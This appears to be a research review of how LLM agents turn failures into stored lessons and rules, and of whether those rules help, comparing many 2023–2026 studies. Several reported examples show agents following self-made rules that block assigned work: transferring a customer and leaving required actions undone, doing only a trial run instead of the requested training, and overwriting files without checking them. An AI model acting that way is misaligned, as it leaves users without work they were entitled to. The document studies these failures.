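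In one printed example, a sound lesson became bad advice. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other "in the same run", which is a good way to recover from an error. But a new session applied the lesson to its first choice in the next run and chose the worse tool, even though failures were listed in the record as independent. The stored lesson still included the same-run condition, but the model didn't apply it. The paper prints three lessons of this type, selected because the model reading them had gone wrong, so they don't show how common the problem is.

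The experiment ended once each agent chose a tool, so no agent saw the result of switching. In practice, the worse tool would still succeed more than half the time, so an agent that switched to it would usually see a success and could easily take that as proof that the lesson was right.

Asking for a lesson may be part of the problem. ReasoningBank prompts the model to explain why an attempt failed and how to prevent the failure, which implies that the agent did something wrong. Adding a note to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time lowered the average rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one neutral instruction for both successes and failures, with the option to state that nothing needs to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

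Neither change worked for every model. Mistral Large 4 chose the worse tool 16.9% of the time with the original instructions, 18.4% with the note and 15.2% with the neutral instruction. It is also unclear whether these changes would make agents miss real problems, because no failure in the experiment indicated a lasting fault.

Some models reached the right conclusion without such help. After one chance failure, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that the failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the better tool. Unlucky failures seem to mislead models more than lucky successes do. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, the models chose it in 0.4% of the next runs when given the lesson and in 0.3% when given an irrelevant note.

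### Rules tied to irrelevant details

An agent can learn the wrong rule from many consistent experiences if they share a coincidental feature. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, give the example of an agent that has seen the word "Urgent!" on its high-priority reports. It may conclude that the word made the reports high-priority, when the real reason was that the incidents were blocking users.

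Their experiments used stored examples with answers instead of written rules and mainly tested a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The results therefore show how a model can draw the wrong pattern from its memory, but not how often a large model would write that pattern down as a rule.

In one experiment, every positive film review in memory carried the tag "[!]". The researchers then added the tag to negative reviews or removed it from positive ones. Both changes test whether the model relies on the tag. A developer could test a written rule the same way, by changing the substance of a case while keeping a detail, or by removing the detail while keeping the substance.

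An arithmetic example shows how strong such an association can become. In the stored problems, the phrase "on Tuesday" always went with doubling a total. A new problem mentioned Tuesday but explicitly ruled out doubling. The model recognised in its response that the correct total was 61, but still answered 122, evidently because it followed the pattern in its memory.

Retrieving more examples made this worse. On another question of the same type, the model correctly answered 50 when it had one to eight stored examples, but with 12 or more it doubled the total and answered 100. The examples all contained the same coincidence, so adding more gave no evidence about whether Tuesday mattered, even though more examples usually make a rule look better supported. One Tuesday problem without doubling would have been more useful than another dozen with it.

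The model's confidence was of little help in spotting errors. It was almost identical, about 0.96, for two programming answers, one right and one wrong. Tran and colleagues therefore developed FAME, a detector that uses the model's hidden states before it answers. FAME measures how these states change when a new question replaces one of the stored ones, and compares that change with the one expected if the model uses the memory correctly.

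FAME's score is the chance that it ranks a random case of false memory above a random faithful one, so guessing would give 50%. It scored 76–97% in the controlled experiments and 72–86% on existing benchmarks for mathematics, programming and reasoning. These figures also cover a different fault, in which the stored examples are right but the model follows what it learned in training instead. For instance, the model sometimes used a function from another version of a software library than the one in its examples.

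FAME requires a set of altered questions and access to the model's hidden states. Whoever writes the questions must already suspect which detail the model relies on. Tran and colleagues suggest looking for words that recur across the stored examples. This would find "Tuesday" but would miss a condition that none of the examples mentions, such as the country where a self-driving car learned to drive.

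## Whether a correct diagnosis is enough for a useful rule

Current experiments suggest that a correct diagnosis is neither sufficient nor necessary for a useful rule. Even if a developer could find and discard every rule based on a false diagnosis, some of the remaining rules might not work, and some of the discarded ones might have been useful.

### Learning from failures alone

To see what agents can learn from failure, Zhao and colleagues started each agent with no lessons and let it learn only from runs that failed. If Sₜ is the agent's set of lessons after task t, τₜ is the record of that run and U is the procedure that revises the lessons, then

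Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ if the run succeeded, and Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, τₜ) if it failed.

A controller program used the official score to apply this formula. It did not show the agent the score or the correct answer, or indicate that every run the agent reflected on had failed.

The researchers tested ten models with three frameworks. ReasoningBank stores separate lessons, SkillOpt edits a single document of instructions, and Evo-Harness maintains general strategies and procedures for specific kinds of task. The four environments covered household tasks (ALFWorld), customer service, website navigation and online shopping. For each model, the researchers chose tasks it had failed three separate times and periodically tested its lessons on a fixed set of held-out tasks.

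The lessons helped agents complete some of the tasks they had failed, but rarely improved results on held-out tasks and sometimes made them worse. On the website tasks, agents completed 3.5% to 15.4% of the tasks they retried, but most ended at or below their initial held-out score. With Evo-Harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on held-out shopping tasks fell from 31.1% to 23.8%. Extending the ALFWorld experiment to 800 tasks did not produce lasting gains either. Some agents did improve, such as Qwen3.5-27B, whose shopping score rose from 21.6% to 32.2% with SkillOpt.

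Some of the repairs may have been luck. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 41% chance of failing it four times in a row (0.8⁴), and could then complete it on the fifth attempt without any lesson.

### Four faults in the lessons

Three annotators compared lessons with the failed runs behind them and looked for four faults. The table gives the share of updates with each fault for two models that used Evo-Harness on ALFWorld. One update could have several faults.

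| Fault | What the lesson does | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | Credits a step that contributed to the failure | 29.9% | 21.2% |
| Misattribution | Misses the real cause, or names an unrelated or unsupported one | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| Distortion | Drops a condition or adds certainty that the evidence does not support | 31.5% | 25.7% |
| Harmful guidance | Turns a wrong or unsupported judgement into an instruction that can cause new failures | 36.2% | 23.9% |

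Each model learned from tasks it had failed, so these rates do not compare the two models on the same errors. The tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol failed may be harder to diagnose. The gap in misattribution could also be due to chance, since the percentages are consistent with 49 of 127 updates for Qwen and 35 of 113 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest misattribution rate, 53.2%, when using ReasoningBank for customer service.

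In an example of false success, an agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched all ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. In its lesson, the agent recommended the exhaustive search as the method that had "successfully located the target statue". An agent that knew the run had failed might not have made this mistake.

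An agent can diagnose an error correctly and still distort the lesson when it stores it as a rule. In one example, a shopping agent got an error because it had started a new search from a results page without first clicking "Back to Search". It diagnosed this correctly, but it stored the rule that it should click "Back to Search" whenever it is on a results page. An agent that followed this rule could never open a product.

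In a customer service task, an agent stored a rule to transfer customers to a human after three unsuccessful explanations. In a later run, the agent had just decided to guide a customer through switching on data roaming, but then cited the rule and transferred the customer instead, leaving six required actions undone. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the run without the rule, so the example shows that the agent followed bad advice, but not that it would have succeeded without it.

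### Keeping only the correct lessons

In the main test of whether correct lessons are enough, people checked the lessons and the researchers kept only the correct ones. They tested Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank on household tasks and customer service, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness on those two and on shopping. In all five settings, keeping only correct lessons modestly improved results on the original tasks. In four of the five, however, the final score on held-out tasks was no higher than the score with no lessons.

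Zhao and colleagues found that the correct lessons remained specific to the steps and conditions of the original task. The choice of held-out tasks may also have hidden some benefit, because the lessons came from tasks the model had repeatedly failed, while the held-out tasks were an ordinary mix. A correct lesson about a rare problem could help whenever that problem arises and still barely change average performance. Testing on held-out tasks with the same known cause of failure would show whether the lessons failed to transfer or had little chance to apply.

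### What feedback and successes add

The researchers then tested Qwen3.5-27B under easier conditions. In one version, the agent saw the official feedback on each failure, which in customer service could include the exact actions it should have taken. This improved results on held-out tasks only by a limited amount. In another, the agent could return to a failed task while reflecting on it and take 5, 10 or 20 more turns to investigate. This also helped a little, but longer investigations added little further improvement.

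Lessons from successful runs helped much more. Used alone, they produced the best final scores on all four websites. Lessons from a mixture of successes and failures also raised scores, though usually by less. However, the successful runs came from tasks that the model had completed in all three preliminary attempts, so the successful and failed runs differed in task as well as outcome. Lessons from easy tasks may apply more widely. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same tasks would remove this problem.

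A failure rules out one course of action but leaves many others open. The prompts in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) reflect this. A model that has both successful and failed runs is told to find the earliest decision at which they diverged, but a model that has only failures must "hypothesize the correct approach".

Other studies found that agents can learn more from failures than from successes. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), rules drawn from failures gave the highest overall score on Gaia2, a benchmark for agents. They worked best on search tasks, where it helps to know which strategies to avoid, while rules drawn from successes worked best on tasks that required a series of actions. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) reports that two methods did better with failed runs than with successful ones, and best with both kinds.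 But when an agent stored lessons without the evidence behind them, failed runs also led to the most regressions, about 9% on each of two benchmarks.

These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues if failures help mainly when the agent can also work out what would have succeeded. Working that out is probably hardest on tasks the agent has never completed. Dividing runs into successes and failures is also crude. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) points out that a failed run can contain effective steps and a successful one can contain mistakes.

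### Why a correct lesson may not transfer

To benefit from a correct lesson, an agent must retrieve it for the right task, recognise whether its conditions hold and adapt it to the new details. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied how these steps fail in coding agents that use memories from other kinds of programming task. The memories helped on average. GPT-5-mini solved 52.3% of tasks within three attempts without memory, 56.0% with short, general lessons and 53.4% with records of the commands from earlier runs.

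The researchers then examined tasks that the agent had completed without memory but failed with it. They describe three causes of this "negative transfer":

- A memory looks relevant but brings in assumptions from a different kind of task.
- A remembered way of checking the work gives the agent false confidence, so it overlooks the new task's actual requirements.
- The agent applies good practice from one task where the new task calls for something else.

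In one case, an agent remembered sound advice to check that the necessary data and model files exist before starting an experiment. When asked to improve a maze-solving program and produce five trained versions of it, the agent cited this advice as a reason to do only a short trial run, and failed the task. In another case, an agent remembered how it had written a file in R and used the same method on a C++ project, overwriting existing files without checking their structure.

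Some of these failures may have had nothing to do with memory, because an agent can fail by chance at a task it completed before. So a plausible explanation of how a memory caused a failure can also be a misdiagnosis.

Kim and colleagues conclude that more abstract lessons transfer better. Among the short lessons, they compared the 30% that revealed most about their original task with the 30% that revealed least. The less specific ones did better, but only by 1.1 percentage points. The researchers also offer a mathematical argument. They represent a memory as the sum of a general part g and a task-specific part s, and define its abstraction as

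A = |g|² / (|g|² + |s|²).

They then assume that the specific part is only noise on a new task, so the benefit always increases with A. This assumes most of the conclusion, and it would imply that "be careful" is one of the best possible lessons.

This argument is incomplete, as the "Back to Search" rule shows. The agent made the rule more general by dropping a condition, but this also made it false. A useful rule has to leave out the details that don't matter and keep the conditions that do. A correct diagnosis explains one failure, but it may not show which other cases the explanation applies to.

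Having a model select or rewrite the agent's stored lessons helped less than retrieving them by text similarity. On three of the benchmarks, the agent solved 58.4% of tasks without memory and 63.0% when a program retrieved the lessons with the most similar text. It solved 59.8% when a model picked the lessons it judged most helpful from 20 candidates, and 60.8% when the model rewrote the retrieved lessons to fit the new task. Kim and colleagues suggest that it is hard to predict at the start of a long task which knowledge the agent will need.

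### Useful rules from false diagnoses

A correct diagnosis does not seem necessary for a useful rule. Some prompts improved about as much from invented errors as from real ones, and some revisions improved harmful replies despite inaccurate critiques.

Melcer and colleagues found something similar when Claude 3.7 Sonnet optimised its own prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. In some runs, they replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones. This did not significantly lower accuracy on any of the three sets. They think the feedback mostly taught general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to avoid the length limit.

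They also traced how one false instruction came to help. In the logic puzzles, the model must work out which of three characters are telling the truth, and occasionally the correct answer for a character is "unknown". Claude gave that answer too often. In one puzzle, a second model acting as critic wrongly claimed that all three characters were truthful, although one character's status could not be determined. The optimiser turned this criticism into an instruction that the puzzles always have definite answers.

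The instruction is false, but it was the most important part of one of the best prompts. When the optimiser saw the real answers, it usually wrote more accurate advice, which was to try several approaches before answering "unknown". Claude often followed that advice only partly and gave up early. The false rule probably worked better because it didn't allow Claude to give up. It also depends on "unknown" rarely being the correct answer, and would cause many wrong answers on a set of mostly unsolvable puzzles.

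### Keeping the rules that raise the score

A developer can avoid judging diagnoses by testing each proposed rule on validation tasks, which are set aside for choosing between rules, and keeping it only if the score rises. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that work with electronic health records. After each batch of tasks, a model labelled the failures by their mechanism, such as a missing date filter, and proposed up to four changes to a short list of rules. The researchers tested each change on up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had failed. They accepted it only if it produced a net gain and caused no more failures on previously completed tasks than the current rules did.

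The table gives results for the model gpt-oss-120b on new tasks of familiar types.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rules | 40.6% |
| One proposed change per batch, accepted without testing | 40.1% |
| Four proposed changes per batch, accepted without testing | 63.5% |
| Changes tested, but one chosen at random | 67.2% |
| Changes tested, but the model chooses without seeing the results | 70.8% |
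| Changes chosen by their test results | 88.8% |
| The same, without grouping failures by mechanism | 84.4% |

Choosing rules by their results made a large difference, which better diagnosis cannot explain because the same model wrote the rules in every version. Grouping the failures by mechanism added only 4.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. But the model also read the failed runs in the version without grouping, so it may have diagnosed them without being asked for a label.

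Test results are a much weaker guide to performance on tasks unlike the validation tasks. Moll and colleagues added the same test to five other methods of storing lessons. With one proposal at a time, all five improved on familiar types of task, by 1.6 to 15.0 points, but on new types the average change was −0.1 points. Their own method improved on new types, from 8.7% to 56.3%. They attribute the difference to its short list, in which the model can revise and remove rules as well as add them.

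A change can also raise the average score while breaking some tasks. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the usual policy of accepting any change that raises the average. This policy accepts a change that breaks many validation tasks, as long as it fixes even more. Across five benchmarks and four models, accepted changes broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks that the agent could already do.

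When there are few validation tasks, a useless rule can also pass by chance. If it changes the results of eight tasks at random, it has a 36% chance of fixing more than it breaks, and a developer who tries five such rules has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one pass. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate how likely a result at least as good as the observed one would be if fixes and breakages were equally common. Five fixes and three breakages are no evidence of improvement, because a result at least that good would occur 36% of the time, whereas eight fixes and no breakages would occur 0.4% of the time.

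The full method also limits how many working tasks a change may break and can penalize each broken task more than a missed fix. It raised final scores by an average of 8.7 points compared with the usual policy. But the calculation covers only one comparison at a time, and the developer reuses the same validation tasks for every proposed change, so rules that passed by luck can still accumulate. A strict test will also reject some rules that bring a small but real improvement.

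Selecting among proposed rules doesn't help if none of them are good. SkillOpt accepts a change only if it raises the validation score, and *SkillOpt* (2026) reports that these scores tracked results on unseen tasks. Zhao and colleagues kept this test in their failure-only experiments, although the agent never saw the scores. SkillOpt's held-out results fluctuated less than those of the other two frameworks but still improved little in most cases. In at least one shopping experiment, no proposed change passed. In a follow-up by Melcer and colleagues on the logic puzzles, testing a single new prompt before accepting it brought no significant gain, but choosing among five did, so the benefit seems to have come from having more prompts to choose from.

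Selection also depends on a reliable score. In an exploratory test by Melcer and colleagues, wrong answers in the validation set lowered accuracy in one of the arithmetic experiments. Even an accurate score would favour the false rule about logic puzzles as long as "unknown" remained a rare answer.

Running enough tests can take a lot of compute. Moll and colleagues' method required 411 agent runs for each batch of 48 tasks, and it helped little with open-ended work on a computer's operating system, where the same kinds of failure rarely recur.

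A correct diagnosis can help a developer choose what to test. For example, a developer who knows that the ban on travel certificates covers only booking changes would include a new booking among the validation tasks.

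## Whether a stronger teacher model is needed

Tests can only select from the principles that some model proposes, so developers often look for a better source of principles, usually a stronger model. This teacher model analyses the errors of a weaker student model and writes principles for the student to follow.

A teacher can contribute three different things:

- The correct answer. A teacher may know that the logarithm of 9 to base 1/3 is −2.
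- A better analysis. Given the same wrong working and the same correct answer as the student, a teacher may notice the lost minus sign, where the student wrote only that powers need care.
- Independence from the mistake. A teacher without the student's habit of solving for a simpler base is unlikely to make the same slip when it checks the work.

A stronger teacher model is needed only for better analysis of the error. An answer key can provide the correct answer, and a different model of about the same strength can provide a diagnosis independent of the model that made the error.

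The argument for a stronger teacher makes three claims:

1. The student cannot diagnose its own errors well enough to write useful rules.
2. The teacher can.
3. The student can follow the rules that the teacher writes.

A fair test of the argument changes only who writes the diagnosis or rule. Few experiments keep everything else the same, including the student model, the failed attempts, the information about them and the writing instructions.

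### Students that write their own rules

The logarithm example comes from a method called LEAP, short for Learning Principles. Zhang and colleagues used the same model at every stage so that no gain could come from a teacher. The model attempts the problems in the three to six worked examples that would go into the prompt anyway, and writes a principle from each wrong attempt. It then condenses these principles into about five points. The developer adds either the full list or the condensed one to the prompt, next to the worked examples, and uses the same prompt for every test question.

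This takes about 34 model calls per task. The table shows some of the results. DROP is a set of reading questions that require calculation.

| Model and benchmark | Examples only | With the full list | With the condensed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, DROP | 72.05% | 79.55% | 78.60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, DROP | 83.40% | 83.60% | 80.00% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 36.35% | 39.30% | 39.65% |
| Gemini Pro, HotpotQA | 28.25% | 23.70% | 25.50% |
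| GPT-4, GSM8K | 93.6% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Claude 2.1, GSM8K | 84.3% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4, MATH | 63.5% | 64.5% | 64.0% |

GPT-4's gain of 7.5 points on DROP is too large to be chance, since the test had 2,000 questions. The other gains are small, and some models did worse. GPT-4-Turbo started 11 points above GPT-4 on DROP and gained almost nothing, so the principles may have led GPT-4 to do something that the newer model already did. The main experiments also don't compare the principles with general advice written without looking at any errors, which did surprisingly well in later studies of prompt optimisation.

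On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, at least one of the two lists of principles beat the plain examples in 37 of 42 combinations of task and model, and both lists did in 24. If the principles had no effect, we would still expect at least one list to win in about 28 combinations and both to win in about 14. The principles therefore probably have a real effect, though Zhang and colleagues chose these tasks partly because the results differed most on them.

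One of their examples shows that a principle can help even when it is only loosely related to the error. GPT-3.5 had to count the musical instruments in a list that also contained four stoves and two lamps. It counted everything and answered 14. When the prompt included a principle about conversation, that irrelevant information can confuse the user, the model left out the stoves and lamps and correctly answered 8. Someone diagnosing the error would have written a rule about checking each item's category.

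*Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) showed that small models can also find principles without a teacher, using a method called STaPLe. The method was applied to open-ended requests, which have a reference response but no single correct answer. The model first writes a reply. It then sees the reference response as a hint and proposes principles for improving the reply, such as being more direct. Finally, it revises the reply using each principle, without seeing the reference response.

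To choose among the revisions, let y₁ be the first reply, y₂ a revision, y\* the reference response, and f a score for how similar two texts are. The value of a revision is

f(y₂, y\*) − f(y₁, y\*) if this is positive, and 0 otherwise.

The method discards requests for which no revision comes closer to the reference. It then trains the model on the remaining sequences of reply, principle and revision, so that the model learns to name a principle and revise its reply without a hint. The researchers repeated this cycle four times with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows each model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the replies.

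| Model | Before training | Trained on revisions only | Trained on principles and revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.9% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 35.6% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.4% | 37.8% | 40.2% |

Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the improvement therefore came without any stated principle. The principles added 1.6 to 2.8 points.

STaPLe shows that a small model can write principles that help it, but it doesn't test diagnosis very closely. The similarity score mainly counts words that two texts share in the same order, so a principle is kept if it moves the wording towards the reference, whether or not it names a fault in the first reply. A stronger model may also have had some indirect influence, because UltraFeedback, one of the four sources of reference responses, relies on feedback from AI models to rank replies.

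The claim that a student can't write useful rules is therefore too strong. But in both methods the student could compare its own response with a correct or preferred one, so neither method shows that a student can write useful rules without one. For agents, a correct diagnosis also isn't enough, since lessons that people had verified rarely helped on new tasks.

### Better explanations of the same error

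The clearest evidence that a better analysis helps comes from programming. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had models write short Python programs and ran each program against tests. When a program failed, a feedback model received the program and the error message and explained the fault. The original model then used the explanation to rewrite the program.

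When the same model wrote the code and the feedback, repair was often no better than writing more programs from scratch. GPT-4 did best when it started with more programs and repaired each one fewer times. With ten initial programs and one repair of each, it solved 1.05 times as many problems as it did with 20 independent programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it solved 0.97 times as many as with the same total number of independent programs.

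Olausson and colleagues then replaced each model's own feedback with feedback from a stronger model. Code Llama received explanations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 received them from GPT-4. In every case, the weaker model did better than it did with its own feedback or with the same number of independent attempts.

This comparison is nearly equal. A student using its own feedback wrote the explanation and the repair in one response, while a student with a teacher received the explanation separately. The teacher could also have been passing on a solution, since GPT-4 was better at these problems than GPT-3.5 and advice to use a different algorithm can contain most of the answer.

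In a cleaner comparison between GPT-4 and people, sixteen programmers explained the faults in 40 programs that GPT-4 had written, with two explanations per program. GPT-4 also explained each program's faults twice. It then attempted 25 repairs from every explanation.

| Difficulty of the problem | Repairs that worked with GPT-4's feedback | Repairs that worked with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
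| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Here only the author of the explanation changed, while the program, the error message and the model making the repair stayed the same. Only 2 of the 80 human explanations contained blocks of code, so GPT-4 was not simply copying a solution.

The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 from people. This difference could account for nearly all of the gap in repair success. If inaccurate feedback never led to a working repair, the success rate with accurate feedback would be 33.3/0.60 = 55.5% for GPT-4 and 52.6/0.9125 = 57.6% for people. That assumption is too strict, because models sometimes make a correct repair after a false diagnosis, and hard problems are harder both to explain and to fix. Still, the estimate suggests that people helped mainly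 by being right more often. People also expressed doubt in 7 explanations, while GPT-4 never did.

The experiment measured whether an explanation helped repair the same program. It did not test whether the explanation would make a good rule for other programs. GPT-4 is also much worse at explaining code than current models.

Several methods, like IterAlign, use a stronger teacher to prevent future errors. In *Retrieved In-Context Principles from Previous Mistakes* (2024), a teacher explains a student's mistakes, groups them by their underlying reasons and writes principles for each task. The method also retrieves relevant past mistakes for each new question. In *LLMs-as-Instructors* (2024), a stronger model analyses a smaller model's errors and uses the analysis to produce training examples. Improvements from these methods don't show that the student needed a stronger teacher. Testing that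 would require having the student write its own principles under the same conditions.

### Instructions from a stronger author

*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this with recent models. It studied skills, which are stored written instructions that an agent reads before a task. The full experiment covered nine benchmarks and nearly 900,000 runs, and combined four models with different skills, computing budgets and harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and handles its replies.

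In the main experiment, the small model Qwen3.5-9B wrote all the generated skills. For two benchmarks, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write new skills using the same methods and training tasks, then gave them to Qwen. One benchmark required agents to follow operating procedures, such as checking a condition before making a payment. The other, SimpleQA, consists of short factual questions. In the Trace2Skill method, a model draws lessons from successful and failed runs and merges them into one skill.

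| Skill given to Qwen3.5-9B | Procedures | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 6.3% |
| A few lines written by people | 62.0% | 6.8% |
| SkillOpt, written by Qwen | 65.3% | 7.5% |
| SkillOpt, written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 7.4% |
| Trace2Skill, written by Qwen | 49.2% | 6.3% |
| Trace2Skill, written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.4% | 6.9% |

On the procedures, using the stronger model to write the instructions made one method much better and the other worse. Jin and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5.6 Sol's Trace2Skill instructions beat the human-written lines by 5.4 points. They beat Qwen's instructions by much more, 18.2 points. Qwen's version was so poor that the method had rejected it in favour of the human-written lines, and the researchers tested it separately.

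The comparison is unequal because GPT-5.6 Sol also carried out the training tasks, so it learned from its own runs instead of diagnosing Qwen's. That might explain why its SkillOpt instructions were worse than Qwen's, since advice based on a strong model's failures may leave out a step that a weak model needs. Each method also produced only one skill per author, so another attempt might have turned out differently.

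On SimpleQA, it made no difference which model wrote the instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol answers more than two-thirds of these questions correctly itself, but a general instruction can't convey thousands of separate facts. A better analysis of a student's errors would not supply the knowledge it lacks.

### Independence without greater strength

The effect of the teacher's independence is harder to study, because a stronger model is usually also a different model. A different model doesn't necessarily give better explanations. GPT-4 was stronger than Llama-2 and independent of it, but its feedback on Llama's errors was only slightly more useful than its feedback on invented errors.

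A second model whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's can still help catch false diagnoses. Third-party review of lessons works partly because two such models rarely approve the same false lesson.

Jin and colleagues' study also illustrates the value of an outside check. They sorted failed runs by cause, using fixed rules where possible. For 305 failures on a mathematics benchmark, they used Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, although it was one of the four models whose failures they were studying. A separate judge, GPT-6 Sol, did not reproduce Qwen's labels, and they excluded the benchmark from every analysis that depended on causes.

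The disagreement doesn't show which judge was right. GPT-6 Sol was also probably the stronger model, so the check can't separate the effect of strength from the effect of independence. An experiment could separate them by comparing the student with another model that is equally good at the task but tends to make different mistakes.

### Following the teacher's rule

Even a perfect diagnosis doesn't help a student model that can't act on it. Zhang and colleagues found an early sign of this problem when they tried LEAP with Llama-2-70B, which was weaker than the other models they tested. They compared how Llama answered the questions using principles it wrote itself and using principles GPT-4 wrote.

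| Principles in Llama's prompt | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 16.2% |
| Llama's, full list | 50.6% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4's, full list | 49.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama's, condensed | 47.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4's, condensed | 51.0% | 13.8% |

This is one of the few comparisons that change only which model wrote the principles. Llama did worse with GPT-4's principles than with its own in three of the four pairs, and every version was worse than no principles. Zhang and colleagues concluded that Llama wrote useful principles but didn't follow them. That is plausible, but they assumed that GPT-4's principles were useful and didn't test them on a stronger student. The principles may instead have been unhelpful, or the longer prompt may have distracted Llama.

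*Evolving to Match Capabilities* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in recent agents by running seven models on 607 tasks, with and without human-written skills. On average, the skills helped every model a little, with no clear difference between strong and weak models. The researchers then selected 103 tasks on which the skills had helped stronger models considerably more than weak ones. On these tasks, the skills raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 31.1 points and lowered the score of the weakest model, Gemma-4-E4B, by 8.8.

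In 86% of the weak models' failed runs on these tasks, the agent broke a requirement that the skill already stated. Some agents treated a file format such as xlsx as a tool they could call. Others worked on an example from the skill as if it were the task, or produced a file that met only some of the requirements. Repeating the requirement in another lesson would probably not have helped them much.

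The 86% figure comes from tasks chosen because weak models had gained little from the skills, so it doesn't describe weak models' failures in general. A long skill may also contain so many requirements that almost any failed run violates at least one. Counting the strong models' failed runs the same way would have shown whether weak models are unusual in this respect.

A stronger model can help by rewriting a skill's instructions so that the student can follow them. Yang and colleagues wrote a guide for this, based on the weak models' failures. According to the guide, a skill should begin with the task and where to save the result, keep examples clearly separate, and end with a check of the result. Each requirement should name an action, its target and the condition for finishing it. The rewriting models saw the task, the original skill and the list of available tools, but not the failed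 runs.

| Author of the rewritten skill | Average score of three weak models (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Original, not rewritten | 29.4 |
| Each weak model for itself | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 38.7 |

The models that wrote the skills all used the same guide and information, so this is good evidence that a stronger writing model can make a difference. It is not evidence of better diagnosis, because none of these models analysed an error. Some of the benefit also came from the guide. When Kimi-K3 received only a one-sentence request to make the skill work for all models, it achieved less than half of its average gain with the guide.

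The choice of teacher also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol's rewritten skills lowered the score of one student, Qwen3.5-9B, from 32.3 to 30.3, while Kimi-K3's raised it to 37.4. The gains could be smaller on new tasks, because the researchers developed the guide from failures on the same 103 tasks used to test it, and each skill was rewritten for a particular task.

Following a rule can also cause the failure. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a skill that SkillOpt had produced with Qwen3.5-9B for answering HotpotQA questions when the relevant text is supplied. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 13.6%. A correct answer still appeared in 74.1% of its responses, compared with 76.8% without the skill. But the skill led the model to fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts, which the scoring program marked as wrong.

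The paper presents this skill as working for one model and breaking another, but it also lowered Qwen's score. Across harnesses, the skill lowered the average score of all four models by 13.5 points and that of the three larger models by 14.3, which implies a loss of about 11 points for Qwen. With the same harness as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.2% with the skill and 66.2% without it. A developer therefore can't predict a skill's effect only from whether the model using it is stronger or weaker than the model that wrote it.

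### When there is no stronger model

The strongest available model has no stronger teacher, so the help a teacher would give must come from other sources. The correct answer is often the easiest part to get, since answer keys, tests and documents can provide information the model lacks.

On SimpleQA, Jin and colleagues compared several ways of giving Qwen3.5-9B that information. Without help, it answered 5.0% of the questions correctly in this test. A skill containing facts from its training questions raised this only to 6.3%. A human-written instruction to admit ignorance and state a search query reduced wrong answers from 263 to 45, but also lowered accuracy to 2.0%. When the researchers answered each query with passages from a collection of web pages, accuracy rose to 60.0%, and it reached 72.0% when they supplied passages with every question. An ordinary web search would probably help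 less, because the collection consisted of pages cited as sources for these questions.

Automatic feedback is a more limited substitute. In one part of the study, the harness returned error messages to Qwen and allowed up to three more tries. The researchers divided Qwen's earlier failures by whether the run had left a visible sign of an error, such as an invalid action or an answer in the wrong format.

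| Benchmark | Failures repaired, visible sign | Failures repaired, no visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 76.9% | 1.3% |
| HotpotQA, text supplied | 63.5% | 1.8% |
| HotpotQA, agent searches | 24.2% | 1.5% |
| Spreadsheets | 21.5% | 17.4% |

Much of this success had little to do with diagnosis. On SQuAD, 98.7% of the repairs corrected the format of the answer. In programming tasks, Qwen saw an error in at least 70% of runs but repaired no more than 2% of them, because the test results were too general to indicate a fix. Feedback also did not improve GPT-5.6 Sol's worksheets. The harness accepted them as valid answers, and accuracy stayed at 12.2% even when the model could also revise them.

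An agent that makes a payment without checking a required condition may get no error message, so someone who knows the procedure has to write the check into the instructions or the tests.

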